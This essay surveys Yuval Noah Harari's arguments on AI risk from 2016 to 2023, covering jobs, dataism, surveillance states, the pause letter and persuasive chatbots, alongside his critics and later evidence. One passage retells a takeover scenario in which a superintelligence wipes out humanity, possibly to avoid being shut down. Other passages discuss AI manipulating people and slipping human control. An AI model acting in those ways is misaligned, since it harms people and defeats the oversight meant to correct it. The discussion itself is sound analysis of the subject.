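# Yuval Noah Harari's views on AI risk, from Homo Deus (2016) to Nexus (2024)

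## Homo Deus and the "useless class", 2016–2017

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem whose books and talks have shaped how many people think about artificial intelligence (AI). He trained in medieval and military history, received his doctorate from Oxford in 2002, and was little known outside his field until he taught an introductory course in world history that, according to Moment's *Yuval Harari* (2017), none of his colleagues wanted to teach. The course became *Sapiens*, which appeared in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. In it, he argues that humans dominate the planet because they can cooperate with huge numbers of strangers, which they can do because they believe the same stories. Gods, nations, money and companies exist only in people's shared imagination, yet nations raise armies and companies own land. Harari's later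 arguments about AI use this idea in two ways. If stories organise the world, an idea can take it over without being true. And if a company can own property without a body or a mind, perhaps a computer program can too.

The sequel, *Homo Deus*, came out in Hebrew in 2015, in English in September 2016 and in the United States in February 2017. Harari begins by claiming that humanity has pushed back famine, plague and war, and argues that it will next try to defeat old age, secure happiness and acquire the powers of gods. *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, the medical editor Richard Smith's account of a talk Harari gave in London in September 2016, notes that he meant the last part literally, with humans designing living things and then making inorganic ones. In the book, AI is one of the means to this end and also the reason most people might have no part in it.

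### The argument for a useless class

Harari (2017) bases his case on an argument that he presents as the current scientific view in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book. He defines an algorithm as a set of steps for making a calculation or a decision. On this view, every animal, including humans, is a collection of organic algorithms shaped by natural selection. The result of a calculation does not depend on what the calculator is made of, so two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic. Harari concludes that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do anything that non-organic ones will never equal.

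The conclusion carries no date, and would be true even if machines caught up with human beings only in the year 3000. Harari needs a second argument, about jobs, to make it a worry for people now at school. An ancient hunter-gatherer had to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth, coordinate the hunt and know which herbs heal. A robot that did all this would be immensely hard to build. A taxi driver or a cardiologist works in a much narrower niche. Harari reckons that 99 percent of human qualities are redundant for most modern jobs, so AI only needs to beat people at the few that remain.

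This view rests on a distinction between intelligence, the ability to solve problems, and consciousness, roughly the capacity to feel. Harari set it out in March 2015 in a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on Edge. Until recently only conscious beings could play chess, drive or diagnose a disease, so people had little reason to separate the two, but computers have intelligence without consciousness. Harari thought they might not become conscious for 500 years, or ever, and that this hardly mattered for employment, because a passenger pays a taxi driver to get from A to B, not for the driver's rich inner life.

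Kahneman objected that he had worried about computers displacing people when he was a graduate student, more than fifty years earlier, and that the problem had not been immediate then. Harari replied with the story of the boy who cried wolf, saying that the alarm had been false before but that the wolf was closer with each generation. The analogy is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't help predict when computers will displace people.

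For his timeline, Harari relied on a 2013 study by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of computerisation. He quoted its figures for single occupations as the chance that people would lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033: 99 percent for telemarketers and insurance underwriters, 97 for cashiers, 94 for waiters and 88 for construction labourers. This overstates the study, which rated how open each occupation was to computerisation and did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. Harari gave archaeologists a risk of only 0.7 percent, partly because the work calls for sophisticated pattern recognition, but also because archaeology makes too little profit for anybody to bother automating it. Most of his argument, however, considers only whether machines can do a job, and not whether anybody would pay to automate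 it.

Harari addressed the standard reply that new jobs replace old ones. The difficulty, he said, is creating jobs that humans do better than algorithms. He developed this point in February 2017 in *Homo Deus*, a talk with the same title as the book, at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York (Harari, 2017). He pointed out that displaced workers in the twentieth century had mostly moved from one low-skill job to another, from the farm to the car factory and then to the till at Walmart. A 50-year-old cashier who has to become a software engineer faces a much bigger change. He added that nobody could guarantee that humans would continue to write software better than computers.

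He calls the people left over the "useless class", who are not just unemployed but unemployable. He expected technology to keep them fed, but feared they would lose their power. He told the Carnegie audience that in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, even Hitler and Stalin paid for schools, hospitals and vaccinations because they needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. Armies already relied on small professional forces and drones, and economies might also come to need fewer people. Elites would then lose their reason to look after the masses, and could spend the money on upgrading themselves. O'Connell (2016), in *Superhuman after all*, a review of the book, found this passage "horribly convincing".

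This argument leaves out political institutions. Harari was not much worried about Sweden, where he expected the welfare state tradition to hold and the government to tax the big companies. He worried more about Bangladesh, whose textile workers could lose their livelihoods to machines in California and have no claim on Californian taxes. If the Swedes would be all right, then usefulness to the elite is not the only thing that keeps a population fed and schooled. Political institutions help too, so the forecast has to consider them as well as machines.

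### Are organisms algorithms?

The scientific dispute is over the first step. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio replied in HuffPost after Harari told an interviewer that current biology could be summed up as "Organisms are algorithms." Damasio grants that genes work as a code and that algorithms guide the construction of a body. He denies that the body is therefore an algorithm, any more than a dish is a recipe. The body consists of living cells, each of them vulnerable, and he holds that this particular chemistry is necessary for feeling. On this view, the abacus is a poor comparison, because sums come out the same in wood and plastic, but there is no evidence that feelings would survive a change of material.

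*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Any creature lives among an indefinite number of things that might matter to it, and it has to settle which of them do before it can calculate anything. It can settle this because its survival is at stake. An algorithm never faces this problem because it works inside a formal setting where problems are already defined. Jaeger and colleagues infer that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computation, even if a computer can simulate parts of them well.

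Harari's argument about the useless class largely survives even if his critics are right. Damasio accepts that machines could surpass human intelligence, and Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can mimic partial aspects of an open-ended world, and a job is only one such aspect. If a hospital only wants a diagnosis, the fact that a machine has nothing at stake does not protect the cardiologist's job. Harari's argument about labour requires only narrow skills and intelligence without feeling, and he and Damasio agree on the second. The critics' objections would weaken his broader claim that no human ability lies beyond machines, and with it the idea that nothing important would be lost if algorithms replaced us.

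### Dataism

That idea belongs to what Harari calls dataism, or the Data Religion, the subject of a public lecture he gave in September 2016 for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the abstract for *The Rise of Data Religion*, Harari (2016) describes a creed in which the universe is a flow of data, organisms are algorithms, and humanity's calling is to build an all-encompassing data-processing system and merge into it. In practical terms, the creed holds that with enough biometric data and computing power, an outside algorithm could understand people better than they understand themselves, which would make elections and free markets as outdated as rain dances.

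He explains its appeal through a history of authority. In medieval Europe, authority came from God through scripture and priests. Over the last two or three centuries, humanism shifted it to human feelings, so that the voter decides who should rule, the customer is always right, and an act that makes everyone involved feel good cannot be very wrong. Now, he joked in the Carnegie talk, authority is going back to the clouds, this time those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

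Harari's example is choosing a book. A medieval reader asked the priest, who recommended the Bible. A humanist wandered round the bookshop and followed a gut feeling. An Amazon customer gets a recommendation based on past purchases and on millions of similar customers. A Kindle, Amazon's reading device, also records which pages people read slowly and where they give up. With face recognition, which Harari called technically feasible in 2017, Amazon would know when the reader laughs or is bored. With sensors on or inside the body, which he thought would probably be possible in five to ten years, it would know how each sentence of *War and Peace* affects the reader's blood pressure. A company with that knowledge could advise people on what to study, whom to date and how to vote. Harari said people make such bad decisions about careers and marriages that the algorithm would only have to beat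 the average human, and people would then trust it as they had come to trust Google Maps.

Harari describes dataism without endorsing it. "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good," he said in Noema's interview *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*. He also said there was a good chance that the superior wisdom of algorithms would turn out to be just a myth, but that people would believe it anyway. This repeats the thesis of *Sapiens*. *Big data, Google and the end of free will* (Harari, 2016), a newspaper essay published the month before *Homo Deus* came out in English, makes the same point that dataism may be wrong about life and still conquer the world, as he thinks Christianity and communism did.

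The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan disputes Harari's neutrality toward dataism. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), she objects to his statement that dataism has already conquered most of the scientific establishment, and reports that three of the four books in the supporting footnote are by non-scientists, including a music publicist. The footnote is weak, but two of Harari's critics partly support the statement itself. Damasio wrote that AI, biology and even neuroscience were "inebriated" with the algorithmic view of life, and Jaeger and his co-authors call the computational view of the mind extremely popular. Narayanan's objection to his neutrality is stronger, because Harari relies on dataism's main doctrine himself. "Organisms are algorithms" appears in the Cambridge abstract as an article of the dataist faith, and it is also the first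 premise of his argument for the useless class.

### Where catastrophe stood

After describing the useless class in *Homo Deus*, Harari reports that thinkers such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom expect humanity to be spared this degradation, because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, might exterminate people first. It might fear that they would shut it down, or it might be pursuing a goal of its own, even one that is harmless in itself. In the scenario Harari retells, a corporation asks the first superintelligence to calculate pi, and it wipes out humanity and converts the universe into a computer to calculate more digits. Harari grants that controlling the motives of a system smarter than its makers would be extremely difficult, but he gives the scenario only a couple of paragraphs and neither endorses nor disputes it.

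Harari gives more attention to the possibility that people could lose control to algorithms without violence, through contracts and courts. The law already treats companies and states as persons that can own land, hold money and sue. Harari asks why an algorithm could not do the same, since Toyota does it without a mind. An algorithm might then own a transport empire or a venture-capital fund and obey no human master. He adds that the gods Enki and Inanna owned much of Sumer five thousand years ago.

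Harari had the same order of priorities in the Carnegie talk. He thought it very likely that *Homo sapiens* would disappear within a century or two, because people would upgrade themselves, or some of themselves, into something more different from us than we are from Neanderthals, and not because of Hollywood-style killer robots. When asked who would end up controlling the algorithms, he said that humans very likely would in the short term. In the longer term, the algorithms might grow too sophisticated for anyone to understand, and authority would pass to them from even the elite. He gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan on the basis of an algorithm's decision and cannot tell the customer why. By Smith's account of the London evening, Harari thought machines were more likely to push people aside than to destroy them, though he suspected that irrelevance might be the worse fate.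 When asked there for some optimism, he cited nuclear weapons, which clever people in the 1950s had wrongly been sure somebody would use.

It is hard to tell how firmly Harari held these views. He told the Carnegie Council audience that he was offering possibilities, not forecasts, and that technology does not determine how people use it. North and South Korea have the same electricity, he said, but from space one is dark and the other full of light. (The comparison still treats AI as something people choose how to use, a view he later gave up.) "This is not a prophecy," he told Time the same year, asking why he would upset people if nothing could be done. Yet minutes after his disclaimer to the Carnegie audience, he named the transformation of the job market as a prediction he would stand behind. Lent (2018), in *Yuval Harari*, quotes him defending his outlook as "a historical prediction,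 not a political manifesto". The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Homo Deus* also noticed that he promises possibilities and then builds a strong case for one outcome. It therefore seems reasonable to hold him to the claims that have dates or can otherwise be checked.

### The forecasts in 2026

One prediction in *Homo Deus* failed quickly. Harari judged that the era when humans were helpless against natural epidemics was probably over. Narayanan contrasted this with the official count of more than six million COVID-19 deaths by 2022.

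Harari's deadline for jobs is 2033, and with seven years to go no unemployable class exists. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Studies of young workers are less reassuring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total headcount (Banque de France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada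 also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (covered by Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

If AI is behind the gap, it is affecting much younger workers than the one Harari described. He pictured a 50-year-old cashier who cannot retrain, while the people in these studies are in their early twenties and are having trouble entering the workforce.

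The occupations differ from his list too. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. Telemarketers roughly fit that pattern, but construction labourers do not. Goldman estimates that building work tied to data centres, which run AI, is 319,000 jobs above trend. It also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a small number for a workforce the size of America's.

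None of this refutes him, because machines' abilities have changed faster than employment has. His doubt about programming as a refuge has held up especially well, now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to census figures in the same Fortune article. The lesson about archaeologists applies much more widely than Harari allowed. Employers can leave a job with a human for years after a machine is able to do it, and whether they will do so until 2033 is an open question.

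Harari did not say when machines would make art, only that he saw no reason why algorithms would fail to master it. AI systems now turn a typed description into a picture, a song or a film clip, and Goldman lists graphic design among the trades under pressure, so people who sell art have not been shielded from automation. Harari based his expectation on the view that art is nothing more than organic algorithms recognising mathematical patterns. AI-made pictures do not establish whether that view is right, since a machine could produce them whether or not human artists work that way.

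The body-reading Kindle was due between 2022 and 2027. Some of the sensors are ordinary consumer goods, such as watches that track heart rate all day and patches that track blood sugar. It is doubtful that their measurements can reveal a reader's feelings. Narayanan argues that nobody can infer an emotion from physical measurements without knowing the context, however many measurements they have, because an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster. People have started asking chatbots what to study and whether to leave a partner, much as Harari expected, but the chatbots' information about them comes mainly from what they type.

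## "Hacking humans" and digital dictatorship, 2018–2021

In *Homo Deus*, Harari imagined a bookseller's device reading a person's body. In 2018 he began to imagine governments using such devices, and he moved the danger from the next century or two to the next few decades. He had only partly made this shift by January of that year, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) reports that he opened by saying that we are probably one of the last generations of *Homo sapiens*. He also warned of "digital dictatorships", regimes that use mass data and AI to watch and control their people more closely than earlier tyrannies could. But he presented these as a smaller worry than the possibility that elites who controlled the data might do something "even more radical" and re-engineer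 life itself.

In autumn 2018 he published *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, a book about present problems, and adapted an essay from it for The Atlantic. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) suggests that the "biggest and most frightening impact of the AI revolution" might be to make dictatorships more efficient than democracies. The essay starts from the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. He thought many of the people behind both feared they were losing their economic worth, and used their political power before that happened. He keeps his argument about the useless class, but now adds that the technology that makes people unnecessary also makes them easier to monitor.

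### The formula

Harari's name for the mechanism is "hacking humans", which means knowing people well enough, through data about their bodies and behaviour, to predict and manipulate their choices. He reduced it to a formula in April 2019, in a debate at Stanford with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The moderator was Nicholas Thompson, the editor of Wired, and the transcript in Thompson, in *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?*, gives it as:

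B × C × D = HH

B is biological knowledge, especially of the brain, C is computing power, and D is data. HH is the ability to hack humans, which Harari explained as creating an algorithm that understands a person better than they understand themselves and can therefore manipulate, enhance or replace them. When he returned to Davos nine months later, he wrote the result as AHH so that it also read as a cry of alarm.

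None of the letters has a unit, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula. But because the factors are multiplied, the product is close to zero if any one of them is. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, uses this to explain why the Gestapo and the KGB could not hack millions of people, because they lacked the biological knowledge, the computers and enough data. He put particular weight on biological knowledge (B). He told Li that search terms and shopping habits reveal a limited amount, whereas sensors could collect data directly from the heart and the brain. He was happy for AI experts to talk to philosophers and historians, but he feared the moment they started talking to biologists. Li pointed out that they had been doing so for about sixty years, since the study of the brain inspired AI.

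As in *Homo Deus*, he set the bar low: the algorithm only has to know people better than they know themselves. One of his examples was a teenager who has not yet realised that he is gay. Harari thought that even a crude algorithm of 2019 would notice before the boy did, and might tell an advertiser or a government and not him. ("I'm not so sure!" said Li.)

Harari also claimed that people who believe in free will are the easiest to manipulate, because they think nobody can manipulate them. Such people assume that any desire they have is their own free choice and never ask where it came from. Harari considers free will a theological mistake, but this psychological claim could be true even if people do choose freely. An experiment could test it, though he didn't cite one at Stanford.

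When Harari asked whether anything in humans was unhackable, Li suggested love. He replied that a machine need not feel love to predict it, and asked how love essentially differed from flu if both are biological processes. Li thought the conversation had assumed an AI so powerful that she didn't know how many decades away it was, and complained of the "super-hyping" of the field. She also objected that his scenario contained only the AI and the few people using it to hack everyone else. It left out the laws, moral codes and international agreements that, she argued, had by and large kept earlier dangerous technologies under control. Her own worries were about bias, privacy and jobs. Stanford HAI's own account of the evening, *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019), likewise puts the abilities Harari had in mind decades or even centuries away.

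Harari agreed that AI was weaker than many people imagined and said this was why he set a low threshold for "hacking" humans. His reply works for prediction but is less convincing for manipulation. A bank may be able to predict that a borrower will default and still have no way to make him pay.

### Democracy and dictatorship as data processors

In the Atlantic essay, Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as competing systems for processing data, an idea very close to dataism. Democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorship gathers them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process everything fast enough to decide well. Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States and its economy lagged behind.

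Harari argues that machine learning could reverse democracies' advantage, because it works better the more data it has. A state that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people into one database will get much better algorithms than a state with partial records on a million. If it orders its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical files, it will pull ahead in medical research too. Concentrating information, which crippled earlier dictatorships, would then become a dictatorship's main strength.

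Harari's real-world example is his own country's surveillance of the occupied West Bank, which he calls a working prototype of a total-surveillance regime. He says Israel uses microphones, cameras, drones and spy software to follow what Palestinians say and where they go, so that surprisingly few soldiers can control about 2.5 million people. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's translation software turned the greeting into "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake.

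Harari's imagined example is North Korea, where everyone might have to wear a biometric bracelet that tracks blood pressure and brain activity. If the sensors detect anger when a citizen looks at a picture of Kim Jong Un, that person is in the gulag the next day. At Davos in 2020, Harari told the audience that their wealth would not protect them, since Stalin's state had watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else. During the pandemic, he said that such a bracelet might help a government stop an epidemic within days, but that the same readings, taken while people watched a video clip, would reveal what amused or angered them.

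Harari thought democracies could go wrong even without biometric bracelets to monitor citizens. Elections might continue while bots, working for a human elite, learned to manipulate voters' emotions better than the voters' own mothers could.

### "Never rebel"

In the Atlantic essay, Harari argues that people should fear AI because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", not because it will become conscious and try to kill everybody, as computers do in science fiction. He sees no particular reason why consciousness should come with greater intelligence. He calls AI "a tool and a weapon unlike any other that human beings have developed", and thinks it will almost certainly let those who already have power consolidate it.

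In Harari's 2018 account, the danger comes from the AI's owner rather than the AI itself. Someone worried about rebellion would consider a perfectly obedient AI a success, but Harari considers it a nightmare if the wrong person gives the orders. He doesn't explain why obedience would matter so much to a tyrant. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, later gave a reason in an essay that Truex quotes in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*. Amodei argues that autocrats have needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people will be.

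In 2020, Harari told an audience at Davos that humanity faced three existential challenges: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He said that by the last he meant "far more primitive AI", not a robot rebellion. In twenty years, he said, somebody in San Francisco or Beijing might hold the complete medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in another country. That country would then have become a "data colony" without anyone having to send soldiers.

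Harari's argument that machines probably won't rebel because they lack consciousness has a gap. The pi-calculating superintelligence in *Homo Deus* needs only a goal, not feelings, to turn on people. Harari separates intelligence from consciousness almost everywhere else, so it is odd that he doesn't do so here. The word "probably" leaves him some room, and elsewhere in the essay he says only that a revolt of *sentient* machines is unlikely in the coming decades.

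The essay's second argument, which doesn't fit well with the first, is that authority is passing from people to algorithms even in free countries. Harari had made this claim in *Homo Deus* and now extended it to government. At Davos he predicted that within a couple of decades the number of humans able to understand the financial system would be "exactly zero". If an AI sets interest rates for reasons no human can follow, it may be obeying somebody, but it's hard to see who could check. Harari didn't reconcile the two arguments in these years, and he later gave up the idea that AI is a tool.

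Li thought AI decisions could be made understandable to people. Harari returned to his example of the bank that refuses a loan, but this time the customer was given the AI's reasons: 2,517 data points, one of which was that the customer had applied on a Monday. He said this explanation would be more honest than a human banker's, but no customer could make sense of it. Li answered that technologists would have failed if they simply dumped 2,000 probabilities on people. Her own medical results arrived as a mass of numbers, and her doctors explained them to her. Harari feared that the human mind is not built to understand such explanations.

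### What he wanted done

Harari's first remedy was to regulate who owns data. He told the Stanford audience that nobody will stop research in biology or computer science, so data is the easiest of the three factors to control. He expected politics, once a struggle over land and then over factories, to become a struggle over data. But data can be in many places at once, and he couldn't say whether the data about his DNA belonged to him, a company, the state or humanity. He doubted that nationalising data would help, since that would only hand the power to governments. He offered no scheme of his own and left the problem to scientists, lawyers, philosophers and "even our poets".

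Harari's second remedy was to match every dollar and minute spent on AI with a dollar and a minute spent exploring the human mind. At Stanford he also asked engineers for tools that work better in a decentralised system than in a centralised one, which he called the best defence of democracy. When Thompson asked how to build such tools, Harari said he was not an engineer and did not know.

Harari's most concrete proposal was an AI "sidekick" that would monitor its owner all day to protect them from manipulation, like antivirus software for the brain. Thompson objected that somebody else's more powerful AI could defeat it, and Harari replied that the sidekick would have the advantage of knowing its owner very well. Li asked whether the owner or the sidekick would be accountable for what the owner did. Nobody pointed out that the sidekick would have to keep the same sort of complete personal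 file that Harari didn't want anyone to get hold of.

Harari also wanted global rules, because he thought humanity would lose from an AI arms race whoever won it. Li was more hopeful, saying that scientists already shared AI research across borders and that a paper written at Stanford that week was available everywhere. Harari answered that somebody in Yemen or Nicaragua could download the paper but would lack the data and infrastructure to use it.

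### Does AI help dictators know more?

The Atlantic essay annoyed the political scientist Henry Farrell enough that he wrote a reply. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued that AI can weaken autocracies by reinforcing their fantasies. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains the reasoning. Authoritarian governments find it very hard to get good data, because officials whose careers depend on the numbers will falsify them. Machine learning can't fix this, and in a country without open criticism, little stops its errors from compounding.

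Farrell admits that the 2022 essay argued from plausibility, and points to the political scientist Eddie Yang for evidence. Yang used a real Chinese company's censorship model to score ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The model had learned from what people dared to say in public after decades of censorship, so it was poor at recognising what they might say in a crisis. More data of the same kind hardly helped, but data from Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China did not censor, helped a good deal. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang concludes that in general, the more repression there is, the less information the training data contains and the worse the AI performs.

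This is a serious problem for Harari's comparison between a billion people and a million, which is based on the number of records and not their quality. It matters less for some of his other examples, because frightened people who censor their posts can't censor their DNA, and few can hide where they go. The bracelet would also solve Yang's problem if it worked, since it is meant to reveal what people are unwilling to say.

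Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that even an accurate surveillance system can produce too many false alarms. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police then have to ignore the alarms or harass a thousand innocent people for every dissident. If they raise the threshold for an alarm, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can't remove this dilemma, but the arithmetic alone doesn't prove that. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce about ten false alarms for the ten threats, which a police force could easily manage. Their stronger point is that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so the data it learns from is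 always out of date.

They also grant that AI is good at finding somebody the state already suspects, and there is evidence that this help matters. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts, and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, the economists looked at what happened when the weather favoured protest. Such weather led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in the technology. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the economists concede that they "cannot directly estimate the effect", so the result is suggestive. They also found that companies with these contracts went on to produce about 49 percent more software products over two years, which supports Harari's suspicion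 that autocracies could lose their old disadvantage in innovation.

Later work on censorship reaches similar conclusions. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, found that China's automated system often disagrees with human censors but is good at profiling users on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese digital authoritarianism as robust and attributes this to AI. Harari was probably right that AI makes repression cheaper. His larger claim, that AI lets a central government make better decisions than a democracy, also requires the government to have good information, and on that point his critics have the better evidence.

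### Can a sensor read anger?

In Current Affairs, Darshana Narayanan directly criticizes the idea of the bracelet, arguing that bodily measurements mean little without context. She adds that cameras would not solve this problem, quoting the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that facial movements have no inherent emotional meaning. If this is right, B, the biological knowledge in Harari's formula, is much smaller than he assumes, and more computing power and data won't make up for it.

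But a bracelet that misreads its wearers could still get them sent to the gulag. The labourer with the bulldozer spent time in custody because an algorithm was wrong. Narayanan makes the related argument against Harari that if people believe machines know them better than they know themselves, they will let a faulty algorithm decide who is employable or a security risk.

The evidence on manipulation is weaker than Harari suggested in 2018, when he wrote that hackers had already learned to manipulate individual voters and that recent elections were a foretaste. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that research on targeted messages hasn't shown huge effects so far, though they might matter for a few important people. But she thinks AI writes very persuasively. Her colleague Jennifer Pan doubts that the effects seen in experiments will persist in a real election, where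 every side uses the same tools and voters have limited attention.

### The industry's favourite critic

The people Harari was warning about still welcomed him. *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum* (Danaylov, 2018) notes that his first big Davos speech came directly after Angela Merkel's and before Emmanuel Macron's. Google invited him to discuss *21 Lessons*, and its podcast Talks at Google (2018) introduced him as one of the world's "most innovative and exciting thinkers". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, asked him in a public conversation whether technology was uniting humanity or fragmenting it. In 2019 Harari co-founded Sapienship, which Bain's *Davos 2020* (2020) calls a multidisciplinary organisation "advocating for global responsibility". In 2020 he shared the Davos programme with the Dutch prime minister.

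Narayanan argues that Harari was welcomed because he repeats Silicon Valley's own belief in the power of computation, and so draws attention away from the harm its companies do now. This is partly unfair, since in the Atlantic essay Harari names Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent and tells readers that they are these companies' product, not their customers. But a warning that Facebook will soon be able to hack anyone is also rather flattering to a company that sells advertising, and Harari's remedies required very little of Facebook in particular. Li spent much of the evening at Stanford disputing his picture of AI, but ended by telling the students to read his books.

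## The warnings after ChatGPT, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, a far more capable large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language). Ten days later Harari published an essay in The New York Times with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, ask whether you would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. They were referring to a 2022 survey in which, they wrote, half of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would end in human extinction or something similarly permanent. The rest of the essay is mostly about what happens to a culture when machines can write.

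Harari also signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's copy lists him among the prominent signatories, just after Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Bengio, a leading AI researcher, signed on the 29th. Harari may therefore have signed before or after his essay came out.

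The letter asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the request did not cover AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market, such as GPT-4. The labs did not pause, and by September Musk had started his own AI company.

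The Economist published Harari's fullest written version of the argument on 28 April, and he gave much the same text as a talk that month at the Frontiers Forum, a science conference. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in July, he stressed that AI was the first tool able to make decisions, instead of warning broadly about "the risk of extinction" (Fortune, 2023). He repeated this point on 12 September at the CogX festival in London. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him comparing AI to an alien species that would take away our power over the world, except that it was coming from California.

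### Language as the operating system

In his Frontiers talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) starts with science fiction, which usually assumes that a machine must be conscious and able to move around in the physical world to be dangerous. He thought the AI of April 2023 was far from meeting either condition but could still be dangerous.

Harari's reasoning begins with the shared stories of *Sapiens*, such as gods, money and human rights. He now stresses that humans made all of them with language, in scriptures, laws and the assurances of bankers, so he calls language the "operating system" of human culture. Printing presses and radios could only spread what people had composed, but a language model can compose text itself. He argues that if AI becomes better than most people at writing stories, laws and scriptures, it can reshape the institutions made from them without needing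 robots. It could even have someone shot by persuading a human to pull the trigger.

In 2023 Harari pointed out that prophets, poets and politicians had controlled people with words for thousands of years, without implanting chips in anybody. His warning about chatbots therefore does not depend on most of what he had said earlier about "hacking humans". His 2019 formula required biological knowledge, and by that formula a chatbot should be nearly harmless, because it has no sensor on anyone's heart or brain. But a chatbot gets its data from conversation. The longer people argue with it, the more data it has about them, and they will never persuade it.

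This argument is better than the one about bracelets because it relies on a technology that already existed and doesn't require anyone to read anger from a pulse. But being able to produce language doesn't give AI control over what people have built with it. A bill becomes law only if a parliament passes it, whoever drafts it. A chatbot's promise to pay you is worth nothing unless a bank guarantees it. In Harari's own theory, a story organises strangers because they all believe the same one. Bots that told each person a different story might well destroy that agreement, but it is hard to see how they would replace it.

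Harari describes two outcomes without separating them. In one, a "curtain of illusions" descends over humanity and nobody notices. In the other, people can no longer hold a meaningful public conversation, and since he defines democracy as a conversation, democracy ends. The second outcome requires much less capable AI. He also uses it to answer people who fear that regulation would let China win. He thinks dictatorships could contain the chaos more easily than open societies, so democracies would lose if AI were left unregulated.

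His evidence was social media, which he and his co-authors call humanity's "first contact" with AI. They say this AI increased polarisation, harmed mental health and "unraveled democracy", even though it only chose which human-made posts to show. Much of their case depends on these claims, which they state as settled in a few sentences.

### Intimacy

Harari's newest point in the talk was about emotional attachment. Social media companies had competed for attention, and he expected the next contest to be over intimacy, which he considered the most effective weapon in any political battle. A chatbot can win that contest without having feelings if it can make people feel attached to it. The argument applies his earlier distinction between intelligence and consciousness to friendship and love.

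His example was Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thought the claim was most probably false, but he was interested that Lemoine had risked a very well-paid job for a chatbot, and he asked what else AI could induce people to do. One engineer is not much evidence about everybody else, and Lemoine acted on a belief about the machine's inner life, which is different from voting as a chatbot advises. Still, the case shows that text alone can produce a strong attachment, even in someone who knows he is talking to software.

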